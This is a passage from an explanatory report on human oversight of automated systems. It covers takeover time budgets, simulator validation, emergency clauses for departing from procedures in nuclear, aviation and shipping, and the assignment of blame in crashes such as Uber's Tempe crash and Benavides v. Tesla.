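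Her simulator sessions could use one alarm with several causes. In one session the valve opens because the coil has cracked, in another because the reaction is running fast and needs the water, and in a third because the outlet flowmeter has failed. She should not know beforehand which cause she will get, or whether anything will happen. The trainer can then time how long she takes to identify the cause, which gives a much better estimate of *t*₂ than the four minutes assumed above.

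### Stopping first and deciding how to restart

When it is safe to stand still, a machine can stop instead of hurriedly handing over control. This puts less time pressure on the driver, but someone then has to get the machine moving again. Kröger and Brettin found that regulations and standards for self-driving cars describe in some detail how a car should come to a safe stop, but barely cover how it should start driving again.

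A stopped car is also not necessarily safe. "Minimal risk" means the least risk available at that moment, and the least may still be too much, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. The risk can change as traffic builds up or it gets dark. Before restarting the car, a remote operator has to establish:

- why the car stopped, and whether the cause has gone
- which parts still work, and how the car can drive with what is left
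- what is happening around the car and to the people inside
- whether moving it is more dangerous than leaving it
- whether the radio link will last until the car is somewhere better

The operator may have been watching an uneventful screen until the call came, and now needs all this information at once. Most of it comes from the stopped car's sensors. If a faulty camera made the car stop, the operator is seeing the road through that same camera, so it can be worth waiting for information from a separate source, such as a passenger or the road authority.

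Kröger and Brettin show that whether to move a stopped car depends on where it is and why it stopped. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane with a partial failure should probably try to reach the hard shoulder, but on the way it might swerve into the next lane, or lose its radio link and end up somewhere worse. A car that stopped on the shoulder because of heavy rain may work perfectly once the rain ends, but the operator could still reasonably leave it there because rejoining fast traffic is riskier than staying. Kröger and Brettin reason through these cases without measuring the risks, but the cases show that knowing the fault has cleared isn't enough to decide whether to restart.

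Laws differ on who makes this decision. Under EU rules, a fully automated car that has stopped may move off only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. In Germany, the remote operator reviews manoeuvres that the car proposes and approves one. In Switzerland, if the car can't move off by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it. Regulation 157, which is written for cars with a driver inside, forbids the car to move off without manual input and requires the automation to stay off until the driver has restarted the engine.

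Sometimes both staying and moving are unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing this by keeping cars off roads where they could not stop acceptably, even if they can drive there well. This would exclude some useful roads, but a planner could make the decision over weeks instead of leaving it to an operator who has only seconds. Their analysis covers privately owned cars. In a fleet, many cars may also stop at once, as Waymo's backlog of requests in San Francisco showed.

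### Testing the whole arrangement

A time budget, a training programme and a restart procedure depend on predictions about what people will do. The NRC's review model describes how to test these predictions in a full simulator before a plant opens, and most of the method also works for other systems.

1. **Set the pass criteria first.** Write down the time available, the required margin and the outcome that counts as success. The NRC separates measures that decide whether the design passes from those that only help to explain the result. Its 2016 guidance has two tests for each action: the crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and every crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available.
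2. **Include situations the procedures don't cover.** The NRC warns against choosing too many familiar "textbook" accidents or scenarios that are likely to go well. One of its examples is a burst steam generator tube at a plant whose radiation monitors have also failed, which removes the main clue. Some scenarios should begin with a long quiet period followed by a flood of signals.
3. **Use ordinary people and the smallest permitted crew.** Participants should be working operators. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier tests and crews chosen because they are good. If the shift supervisor is normally at the far end of the site, the test should put the supervisor there.
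4. **Keep the anomaly secret.** Operators should have normal training, without rehearsing the scenarios. Those running the test need training as well, because a tester who knows the answer can give it away by a look or a question. People whom the operators telephone during the test should answer from a script.
5. **Time each stage separately.** Record when the crew noticed the problem, when they understood it and when they acted. Some of the company commanders whom Shattuck and Woods studied misread the situation and still chose the right action by luck, and a test that recorded only the action would have passed them.
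6. **Let outsiders judge the result.** Under the NRC's criteria, nobody who worked on the design may belong to the validation team. A failure on a pass-or-fail measure has to lead to a correction before anyone accepts the design. If operators can't do the job reliably in time, the company should consider automating it.

Even an unannounced anomaly isn't a complete surprise in a simulator, because people there know that something will probably happen. A company can reduce this effect by including the test in a routine training session, or by running many sessions in which nothing goes wrong. The company should not cause real faults in a running plant. It can similarly test someone who approves an AI agent's actions by planting a harmful request among routine ones, with the action disabled, and seeing whether the person refuses it.

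A clean set of passes from a few crews is weaker evidence than it looks. If a takeover fails with probability *q*, the chance that *n* independent crews all succeed is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 0.39 and six crews, this is about 0.05, so six successes out of six are just about compatible with an arrangement that fails 39 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent, a company would need 59 successes in a row. Few companies have that many crews, so the measured margins matter more than the number of passes. Six crews that finish with ten minutes to spare are much more reassuring than six that finish with ten seconds. The NRC also advises allowing for more variation in real operation than in the tests, and recording what the tests left out, such as pressure to keep producing.

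Testing on this scale is expensive, and the NRC wrote the model for large water-cooled reactors. Some newer reactors may run with few operators or without a conventional control room, and a full review would waste effort on them. For newer designs, NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets reviewers fit the review to the plant. They characterise the plant and how people will run it, pick the features that matter most for safety, screen out less useful reviews, choose standards for the rest and assemble a plan. However, reviewers rely largely on an analysis of foreseen accidents to judge which human actions matter, so they could leave out an action that matters only in an unforeseen one. It would be prudent to keep at least one unfamiliar scenario in every plan.

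Validation results also go out of date, so the NRC wants companies to keep monitoring whether operators can still perform the actions, and to protect the relevant procedures and equipment from careless changes. It doesn't expect them to repeat the whole validation periodically. A software update that moves the valve-position alarm to another screen could add a minute to *t*₁ without anyone changing the time budget.

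An inspector can often tell without a simulator that an arrangement exists only on paper. The following signs should prompt a test:

- The takeover time in the safety documents is a designer's estimate, and nobody can produce a measurement.
- Every drill takes place on the day shift, with a full crew who know the scenario.
- The person with final authority has never used the override, even in training.
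- The budget starts when the fault occurs, although the first alarm comes minutes later.
- The plan relies on a supervisor or remote operator who may be dealing with another emergency at the time.
- Crews have failed drills, and the only response was a reminder to be more careful.

At the hypothetical plant, the inspector could ask the night-shift operator to show how she would stop the water to a hot vessel, and time her.

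## Departing from procedures in an emergency

A rule may forbid the action an operator needs to take in an emergency, even when she has the time, the skill and the right diagnosis. Designers can remove some of these conflicts beforehand, but not those that arise from situations nobody foresaw. Nuclear power, aviation and shipping therefore have legal clauses that let a named person break the rules in an emergency, under stated conditions.

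### The nuclear clause

Until 1983, American nuclear plants had no clause allowing them to depart from their licences in an emergency. When NRC (1982) proposed one, it explained that its regulations did not allow departures under any circumstances, and that companies were understandably reluctant to depart from their licences in an emergency. Each licence comes with *technical specifications*, a long set of operating limits, routine tests and required responses to equipment failures. These are based on the conditions engineers analysed during licensing, so they can be wrong in an accident that engineers did not analyse.

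The reactor at Three Mile Island had accumulators, which are tanks of water under pressurised nitrogen that empty into the reactor when its pressure drops. During the accident, the crew needed to isolate these tanks while the system was still at substantial pressure, to keep nitrogen out of the core. The technical specifications prohibited this, and nobody had foreseen the need for it. The NRC also gave the examples of several failures at once bringing two emergency procedures into conflict, and of a routine test falling due during an emergency, which could distract the crew or put equipment they need out of use.

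The resulting clause is section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition, a company may take "reasonable action" that departs from its licence or technical specifications in an emergency. It may do so only when the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". Under section 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. At a plant that has shut down permanently, a certified fuel handler can approve it instead.

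A group that reviewed the lessons of Three Mile Island had wanted the most senior NRC official available to agree to each departure as well. The Commission refused. Such agreement would amount to amending the licence without the proper procedure, which there would be no time to follow. It would also tend to shift the burden of safety from the company to the regulator, and the NRC staff on site might not be qualified to judge the action. In function-allocation terms, the Commission was avoiding an authority–responsibility mismatch.

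Chilk (1982) recorded in *Staff Requirements* that the commissioners unanimously supported the proposal. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought a senior operator should make the decision, because he understood that ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications.

### Who may approve a departure

Gilinsky's argument is about knowledge, but the NRC came to interpret the clause in terms of rank. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, explains that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If someone higher in the company's chain of command is available, the decision passes to them. That person needs neither an operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement.

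The draft responded to confusion over a security plan template that the NRC had approved in 2004. The template required the company's highest-ranking official, such as the emergency director, to get a senior operator's approval. The NRC said companies could require both people to agree but did not have to.

This interpretation keeps the chain of command clear, but it can move authority from someone who knows why a limit exists to someone who doesn't. Requiring both people to agree would prevent that but take longer. A company could reasonably require agreement when both are in the control room and otherwise let the senior operator decide alone.

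Part 53, the new licensing route for advanced reactors, has its own version of the clause. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* repeats the conditions almost word for word and puts them in the same paragraph, (h), as the rule on who can approve a departure. The main change is that at a self-reliant plant, whose safety doesn't depend on human action, an operator working under the general licence can approve the departure. The wording doesn't require a second person, so an operator on duty alone could apparently approve their own departure.

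Both sets of rules also contain a separate power for national security emergencies. For Part 53, it is in eCFR's *§ 53.1502 Specific terms and conditions of licenses*. This power is for meeting objectives set by the national command authority, whereas the ordinary clause is only for protecting public health and safety.

### Pilots and ships' masters

Under 14 CFR 91.3(b), the pilot in command may deviate from any of the general operating and flight rules in Part 91 during an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot doesn't need anyone's approval, since there may be nobody to ask, but must send the FAA a written report if it requests one. Under a separate rule, a pilot who deviates from an air traffic instruction must tell the controller as soon as possible.

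Rule 2(b) of the 1972 regulations for preventing collisions at sea requires sailors to take account of special circumstances that may make a departure from the rules necessary to avoid immediate danger. Under Rule 2(a), the regulations do not excuse anyone who neglects a precaution required by ordinary seamanship. Together, these provisions make departing from the rules a duty in some cases. An officer who holds course into a collision can't defend the decision by pointing to the right of way.

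The ship master's *overriding authority* protects the master from the company, but does not give a general exemption from the law. Under the International Safety Management Code, a shipping company must state in its safety management system that the master has the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions about safety and pollution. The international convention on safety at sea also forbids the owner, the charterer or anyone else from stopping the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety.

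| Power | Condition | What the person may set aside | Who decides | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 50.54(x) and (y) | Emergency, immediate need, no equivalent permitted action apparent | Licence conditions and technical specifications | A senior operator or someone of higher rank, beforehand | Within an hour, then in writing |
| Pilot, 91.3(b) | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Part 91's rules, as far as the emergency requires | Pilot in command | In writing, if the FAA asks |
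| Collision regulations, Rule 2(b) | Special circumstances and immediate danger | The collision regulations | Not specified | None in the rule |
| Master's overriding authority | The master judges a decision necessary for safety or the environment | Company instructions | Master | None in the rule |

This last power is harder to exercise on ships without crews. The International Maritime Organization has been drafting a code for autonomous ships and scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026. The drafters agreed that every ship, however automated, should have a human master. The master may work ashore and, under some conditions, be responsible for several ships at once, but must have the means to intervene.

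This preserves the master's right to decide, but the master can use it only while the radio link works. A master with several ships in trouble may also not have time to attend to each one. If the link fails, the ship's software has to apply Rule 2(b) on its own. Its developers would have had to write design rules for "special circumstances", although the clause exists for circumstances that rules don't cover.

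### Four tests, in order

An operator can apply the nuclear clause by asking four questions. Suppose the hypothetical chemical plant adopts a similar clause that lets any senior operator on shift approve a departure from procedure. The coil leaks again, and the operator closes the water valve, as she is now allowed to. But the reaction is still giving off heat, and without cooling the vessel will be in danger of bursting in 12 minutes.

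The chemical that stops the reaction takes one minute to inject and four to work, so she has to start injecting it within 12 − 1 − 4 = 7 minutes. But under the site rules, only the shift supervisor may inject it, and the supervisor is 15 minutes away.

1. Is there an emergency? Yes, because the vessel could burst and injure people. If she stood to lose only the batch, the rule would still apply.
2. Is the action needed immediately? Yes, since the supervisor would arrive eight minutes too late. With a day to spare, the company could change the rule instead. The NRC did not intend its clause for cases where there is time to amend the licence, and NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* describes a separate procedure for companies that ask to operate temporarily outside their licence conditions.
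3. Is there no permitted action, of equivalent protection, that is apparent to her? She may reopen the water valve, but that would add heat. She may open a vent, which would lower the pressure for a while without stopping the reaction. If the plant had an empty dump tank ready, draining the vessel into it might protect people just as well, and she would have to do that.
4. Has the named person approved it beforehand? She telephones a senior operator in the next unit, who asks for the temperature and the level in the vessel, then agrees.

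If the first three questions take her two minutes and the call takes another two, she starts the injection with three minutes to spare. Acting "immediately" here still leaves time to think and ask. She asks for approval last because the approver needs the other answers.

The word "apparent" in the third test means that the operator is judged by the alternatives she could have recognized at the time. If an investigator finds a permitted alternative after a week of study, that does not show she was wrong to depart from the procedure. Her decision would be harder to defend if the alternative had been on a card beside the panel.

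The fourth test is the most likely to make the clause fail in practice. If no senior operator answers the telephone within the seven minutes, she has no permission to act. A company that adopts such a clause should therefore include the time needed for approval in the time budget and make sure an approver can be reached on every shift. It also should not expect too much from a second opinion, since the supervisors in the Michigan pipeline case made the same mistake as the operators.

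Permission is also useless if a machine physically blocks the action, so the company has to settle final authority over the injection controls separately.

### Sticking to a procedure and leaving it

An operator can't tell from any of these clauses whether departing from a procedure is wise. Sidney Dekker's *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003) describes two ways people can go wrong, which also appear in the nuclear research that Shattuck and Woods cite. They can keep following a procedure that doesn't fit, or adapt it without knowing enough. Urging them to follow procedures more strictly encourages the first failure, and urging them to be flexible encourages the second.

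Swissair Flight 111 is the usual example of the first. On 2 September 1998, the pilots of the MD-11 smelled something unusual in the cockpit on the way from New York to Geneva. They saw smoke, turned towards Halifax in Canada and began the smoke checklists. They were too high and too heavy for a normal landing, so they turned away from the airport to lose height and prepare to dump fuel. The checklist for smoke of unknown origin could take up to half an hour, because the crew had to switch off electrical systems in turn to find the source. About 21 minutes after the first smell, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 229 people aboard.

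Skipping the checklist and the fuel dump might not have saved the flight. Canadian investigators calculated that, from any point after the descent began, the fire would have disabled the aircraft before the crew could land. The pilots also could not see the fire, which was spreading above the ceiling. The case is better evidence against the checklist than against the crew. In 2005, the industry published a template for smoke checklists that begins with a reminder that the crew may need to divert.

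Alaska Airlines Flight 261 is an example of the second failure. On 31 January 2000, the stabiliser on the tail of an MD-83 jammed after take-off from Mexico. The crew tried the checklist, but it didn't free the stabiliser. The aircraft was still controllable, and they flew on for about two hours before running the trim motor again. The stabiliser broke free and moved sharply, and the aircraft dived thousands of feet before they regained control. About ten minutes later the mechanism failed completely, and all 88 people aboard died.

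The NTSB attributed the accident to worn screw threads that maintenance staff had not lubricated enough. Nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots that the threads had failed, so they could not have known what running the motor would do. The NTSB recommended that pilots with a faulty but controllable aircraft complete only the relevant checklist and, if that doesn't fix the problem, land at the nearest suitable airport.

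That advice would have suited Flight 261, and it limits adaptation where it is most dangerous. As a general rule, though, it would fail whenever the checklist is wrong or too long, as happened on two later flights.

### US Airways 1549 and Qantas 32

On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, at about 2,800 feet over New York. The crew had about three and a half minutes before the aircraft reached the Hudson River. The checklist for losing both engines was three pages long and was meant for a failure at cruising altitude, which would leave a crew far more time.

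Within seconds, Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity. He did this before asking for the checklist, which would not have reached that step until much later. First officer Jeffrey Skiles then followed the checklist from the beginning, trying to restart the engines. The NTSB found that starting the unit early improved the outcome because it kept electrical power available, which preserved the flight computers' normal protections.

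Skiles got through only about a third of the checklist before time ran out. The crew never reached the part on ditching, which included pressing a button to close openings in the lower fuselage. Missing that step probably made little difference, because the impact tore the fuselage open anyway. All 155 people aboard survived.

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The aircraft was still controllable, so the crew had time to hold near Singapore and work through the procedures that the computer displayed, which took about 50 minutes.

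The crew followed the computer's sequence for most of that time. The clear exception came when the fuel tanks became unbalanced. The procedure called for moving fuel between them, but the crew declined because they didn't know whether the damage had left the fuel system intact. They also tested how the aircraft handled before committing to landing, a step that was not in the computer's sequence. They landed nearly two hours after take-off, and all 469 people aboard were unhurt.

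| | US Airways 1549 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | About three and a half minutes | Nearly two hours |
| What the crew changed | Started the auxiliary power unit early | Declined to transfer fuel; added handling checks |
| What they left undone | Most of the checklist, including the ditching steps | The fuel transfer |
| Why | The checklist assumed more height and time | The step assumed an undamaged fuel system |

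Both crews started from the procedure and changed particular steps. Neither change would have done much harm if it had been wrong, because starting a turbine too early does little damage and the Qantas crew could still have transferred the fuel later. The Alaska crew could not undo what the trim motor did. An operator who is unsure should therefore prefer a departure she can reverse, and should be most reluctant to disturb something damaged while the system is still under control.

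This doesn't settle harder cases such as the hypothetical plant, where injecting the chemical and letting the vessel burst are both irreversible. We also can't tell from two successful flights how often similar departures from procedure fail.

### Whether emergency powers invite routine violation

A manager could object that if people may lawfully break a rule in an emergency, they will start treating ordinary situations as emergencies. People do gradually stop following rules in ordinary work. In 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, mixed uranium solution in steel buckets to save time and poured about seven times the permitted amount into a tank. This started a chain reaction that killed two of them. The company had written the bucket method into its manual without the regulator's permission.

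The departure in that case did not involve an emergency clause. It was convenient, repeated and hidden. The nuclear clause requires an urgent danger, a named approver and a report. Under the reporting rule in the eCFR, an American company must notify the NRC of a departure within an hour, unless it has already reported the event by declaring an emergency. A written report follows. Part 53 of the eCFR sets the same one-hour limit.

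The NRC has kept the requirement to report a departure within one hour while relaxing others. In *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*, Pham (2026) told staff to stop citing companies for failing to make certain other event reports, until 23 November 2026 at the latest.

These reports also provide a rare count of how often people use an emergency power. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* used data from 2000 to 2022 to estimate a rate of 0.005 notifications a year per operating reactor, the lowest of the 14 kinds of event it listed. That is one every 200 years for each reactor, or about one every two years across the 90-odd American reactors. Automatic reactor protection systems triggered 0.466 notifications a year per reactor, more than 90 times as many.

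The count probably misses some departures. A company doesn't have to file the separate notification if it declares an emergency and reports the departure with that declaration, and an event serious enough to justify a departure will often lead to one. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, each reactor would use the power only once in 20 years. This is consistent with the Commission's expectation in 1982 that the power would rarely be used.

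The figure can also help an inspector to spot misuse. If departures at one reactor happen independently at rate *r*, the expected number in *t* years is *m* = *rt*, and the chance of two or more is

P = 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*)

Over ten years at the NRC's rate, *m* = 0.05 and P is about 0.0012, or one in 830. Two departures at one reactor within a decade would therefore be worth investigating. Both might be justified, since one serious accident could require several departures, but two departures from the same rule would suggest that the company should have asked to change that rule.

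A low count can't show that operators use the power when they should, because nobody files a report when a crew follows a rule it ought to have broken. Reluctance to break rules was the reason for the clause. The other powers are even harder to assess. The FAA receives a report under 91.3 only if it asks for one, and neither Rule 2(b) nor the master's overriding authority requires a report, so a complete count is impossible for pilots or ships.

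Whether people dare to depart from procedures depends heavily on how the departure will be reviewed afterwards. In 1982 the NRC said it would examine every departure carefully and might disagree with some, but would take enforcement action only if the company had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. It also admitted that its proposal gave little guidance on when a departure was appropriate and set no standards for enforcement decisions. Operators would therefore have to guess what a reviewer would later consider reasonable.

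A company can reduce the guesswork by working through hypothetical cases in training, including some where operators should follow the rule. It can also promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a reasonable departure from procedure that turns out badly. At the invented plant, the drill should include the phone call to the approver, because an operator who has never asked permission to break a rule may spend most of her seven minutes deciding whether to ask.

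## Deciding who was responsible after an accident

Suppose the coil cracks while the original site rule still applies. The reactor operator waits for the shift supervisor, and the vessel bursts. An investigator who already knows about the crack will easily conclude that she should have shut off the water. A fairer judgement takes four questions, in this order:

1. What could the operator know at the time?
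2. What could the operator do in the time available?
3. Who set those limits?
4. What did the law require of each party?

The first two establish what anyone could reasonably have expected of her. The third includes people who were nowhere near the control room. An investigator who begins with the fourth will tend to consider only the operator, because job descriptions and traffic laws usually name whoever is at the controls.

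In the example, the temperature barely moved for twenty minutes, so the operator's only clue was a slowly opening valve with no alarm on it. When the temperature alarm sounded, the site rule barred her from closing the valve. The company chose the alarms and wrote the rule that put her in a double bind, so it bears most of the responsibility. She would bear some of it if she had not even called the supervisor.

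### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

Elish's main cases are Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447. Less than two weeks after the nuclear accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A later news agency story mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made it hard to control. Coverage of the Air France crash concentrated on the pilots' confusion. One CNN story didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew the airspeed probes could ice up and had begun replacing them.

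The way autopilots are certified partly explains why pilots are blamed for accidents. Under its certification, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If an accident arises from the way the pilot and the autopilot interact, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame. American regulations also still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although computers now do much of the flying.

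Elish does not think operators are always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software. By the time the accidents became widely known, nearly two years after the first, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have seen that the machine had malfunctioned. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when the news breaks at once, when they could see that something was wrong, and when the machine did what its designers intended.

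A few headlines can't show how common this is. Elish was writing about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and left legal liability aside. The idea also combines two claims, that the operator took most of the blame and that the operator had little control, and it is easy to establish the first and assume the second without separate evidence.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was sitting at the wheel to take over if necessary.

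Vasquez could have seen Herzberg. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the streetlights were adequate and nothing blocked the view. But Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a phone, which was streaming a television show the whole time. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it.

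There was also time to act, though not much. The car came out of a curve 243 feet from the point of impact, travelling at about 44 mph, or 64.5 feet a second. On that road it could brake at 0.92 times the force of gravity, or 29.6 feet per second squared, so it needed

64.5² / (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

to stop. That left 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, for noticing Herzberg and reacting. The NTSB allowed more for braking and put this figure at 1.9 seconds, or 3.5 seconds for a driver who noticed Herzberg when the software did. Uber told its operators to keep a foot hovering over the brake pedal, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive one would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

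Uber set most of the limits. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then waited a second before acting, a delay meant to filter out false alarms and give the operator time to act. By then braking could only have reduced the force of the crash, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking in that case. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system, whose radar might have interfered with Uber's equipment. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the collision or reduced its force.

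About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. A camera recorded every operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's.

Arizona law required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and banned them from watching video. It also required pedestrians outside a crosswalk to give way. It imposed very few requirements on companies testing automated cars. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. These are safety findings. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars parties from using its reports in civil suits for damages.

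Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for charging Uber, and the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that a crash was inevitable with nobody else in the car.

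The case supports the first half of Elish's idea, since nobody at Uber faced charges for decisions that had removed several layers of protection. It supports the second half less strongly, because Vasquez could have watched the road even though she could not change the software.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car crossed a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was injured. As in the Katy crash, the driver was pressing the accelerator, which kept the car from braking by itself.

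McGee knew he had stopped watching the road, and he could have pulled over to find the phone. The dispute was mainly over Tesla's part in the crash. The victims' side argued that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car had helped cause the crash, as Curley reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Tesla said McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

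In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's part of the compensation came to $42.6 million, so if *D* is the total,

*D* = 42.6 / 0.33 ≈ $129 million

The other $86.5 million or so corresponds to the share of McGee, who had already settled with the victims' side. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total, even though it had only a third of the fault.

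Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That reason is not very convincing, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company itself behaved, even if someone else behaved worse. A fairer question is whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough under Florida law. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share.

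The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In November, Tesla was still urging the federal appeal court to vacate it, as Curley reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026), so the result could change. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) interpreted the verdict as a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries. The verdict at least shows that a jury can assign most of the fault to the driver and still hold the manufacturer liable.

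### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise steers a Ford and controls its speed on certain highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must still watch for hazards. On 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, killing the other driver. Eight days later, another hit two stationary vehicles in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. Skores reported in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that neither the Ford drivers nor the automation braked or steered away.

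In March 2026, the NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation led to the driver distraction that caused the San Antonio crash. The distraction was probably the car's navigation screen. Collision Repair Mag quotes the NTSB's finding that Ford's driver monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement". The NTSB found that the driver in the Philadelphia crash was drunk, had possibly used cannabis and was probably using a phone. She was also driving about 27 mph over the limit through a work zone. The NTSB criticised Ford for not properly connecting its speed-management feature to BlueCruise.

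Ford responded that investigators had found no quality defects or equipment failures. This is the situation Elish describes, in which every part works as specified and only the driver has failed. The NTSB still asked Ford to improve the monitoring and reduce speeding, and asked federal regulators for performance standards and crash recorders. No federal rule currently requires these systems to record data in a crash, and without a recording it is hard to establish what a driver could have known or done.

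### How people divide blame

Experiments give some idea of how jurors and newspaper readers assign blame in such cases. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second one who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

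Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient toward the makers of faulty automation, and suggested setting safety standards by law instead. The Benavides jury did assign the driver the larger share of responsibility, but its $243 million verdict against the manufacturer was not lenient. Jurors hear weeks of evidence about the company, whereas the study participants read a short description.

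Liu and Du found a bias in the other direction in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*. People judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it than when a human had caused an equivalent one. This is compatible with the earlier result because it concerns crashes with a single cause. Real accidents under shared control often have at least two causes, and the experiments suggest that people blame operators more in those cases.

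### When the operator could have done better

In all of these road crashes, the driver neglected a duty that an ordinary person could have met without special training, such as driving sober or leaving a dropped phone on the floor. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that operators are usually scapegoats.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recommend that people who study accidents generally assume that operators acted in good faith and used their best judgement. They see accidents as products of whole systems and criticise AI developers for pushing responsibility for safety onto front-line staff and users. Assuming good faith is sensible when trying to prevent the next accident, because blaming one driver does nothing about the other drivers in the same position. But courts would excuse too much if they adopted this assumption as a rule, and operators who never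 had to answer for anything would have less reason to pay attention.

The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, which means considering whether another person with the same training would have done the same in that position. Many people would gradually lose concentration in a car that nearly always drives itself, and a company that relies on their attention should expect this. Far fewer would stream a television show. The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction both as a typical effect of automation complacency and as deliberate. These descriptions are probably compatible, since boredom makes a phone tempting but she could still have left it alone.

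We can't tell from Uber's records how unusual her phone use was. The company employed 254 operators in Tempe. Over about ten months, its video reviews caught 18 of them breaking the ban on phones, and it dismissed nine. But Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation. Phone use was nearly universal if managers checked only 20 people, but rare if they checked thousands of recordings. Either way, Uber knew that some operators used phones at the wheel, and it still removed the second employee.

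The operator and the company can both be seriously at fault. A jury that divides damages must assign shares that add up to 100 percent, but moral responsibility has no fixed total, and evidence against a driver does not by itself clear the manufacturer.

### Settling responsibility by law beforehand

Trials settle these questions years late. Britain and the European Union have each tried to settle part of them in advance.

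Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of *user-in-charge*, someone who sits in a position to drive while an authorised car drives itself. That person generally commits no offence if the car drives dangerously or runs a red light. Instead, a company authorised by the government is responsible for the driving, and it can be fined or lose its authorisation. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

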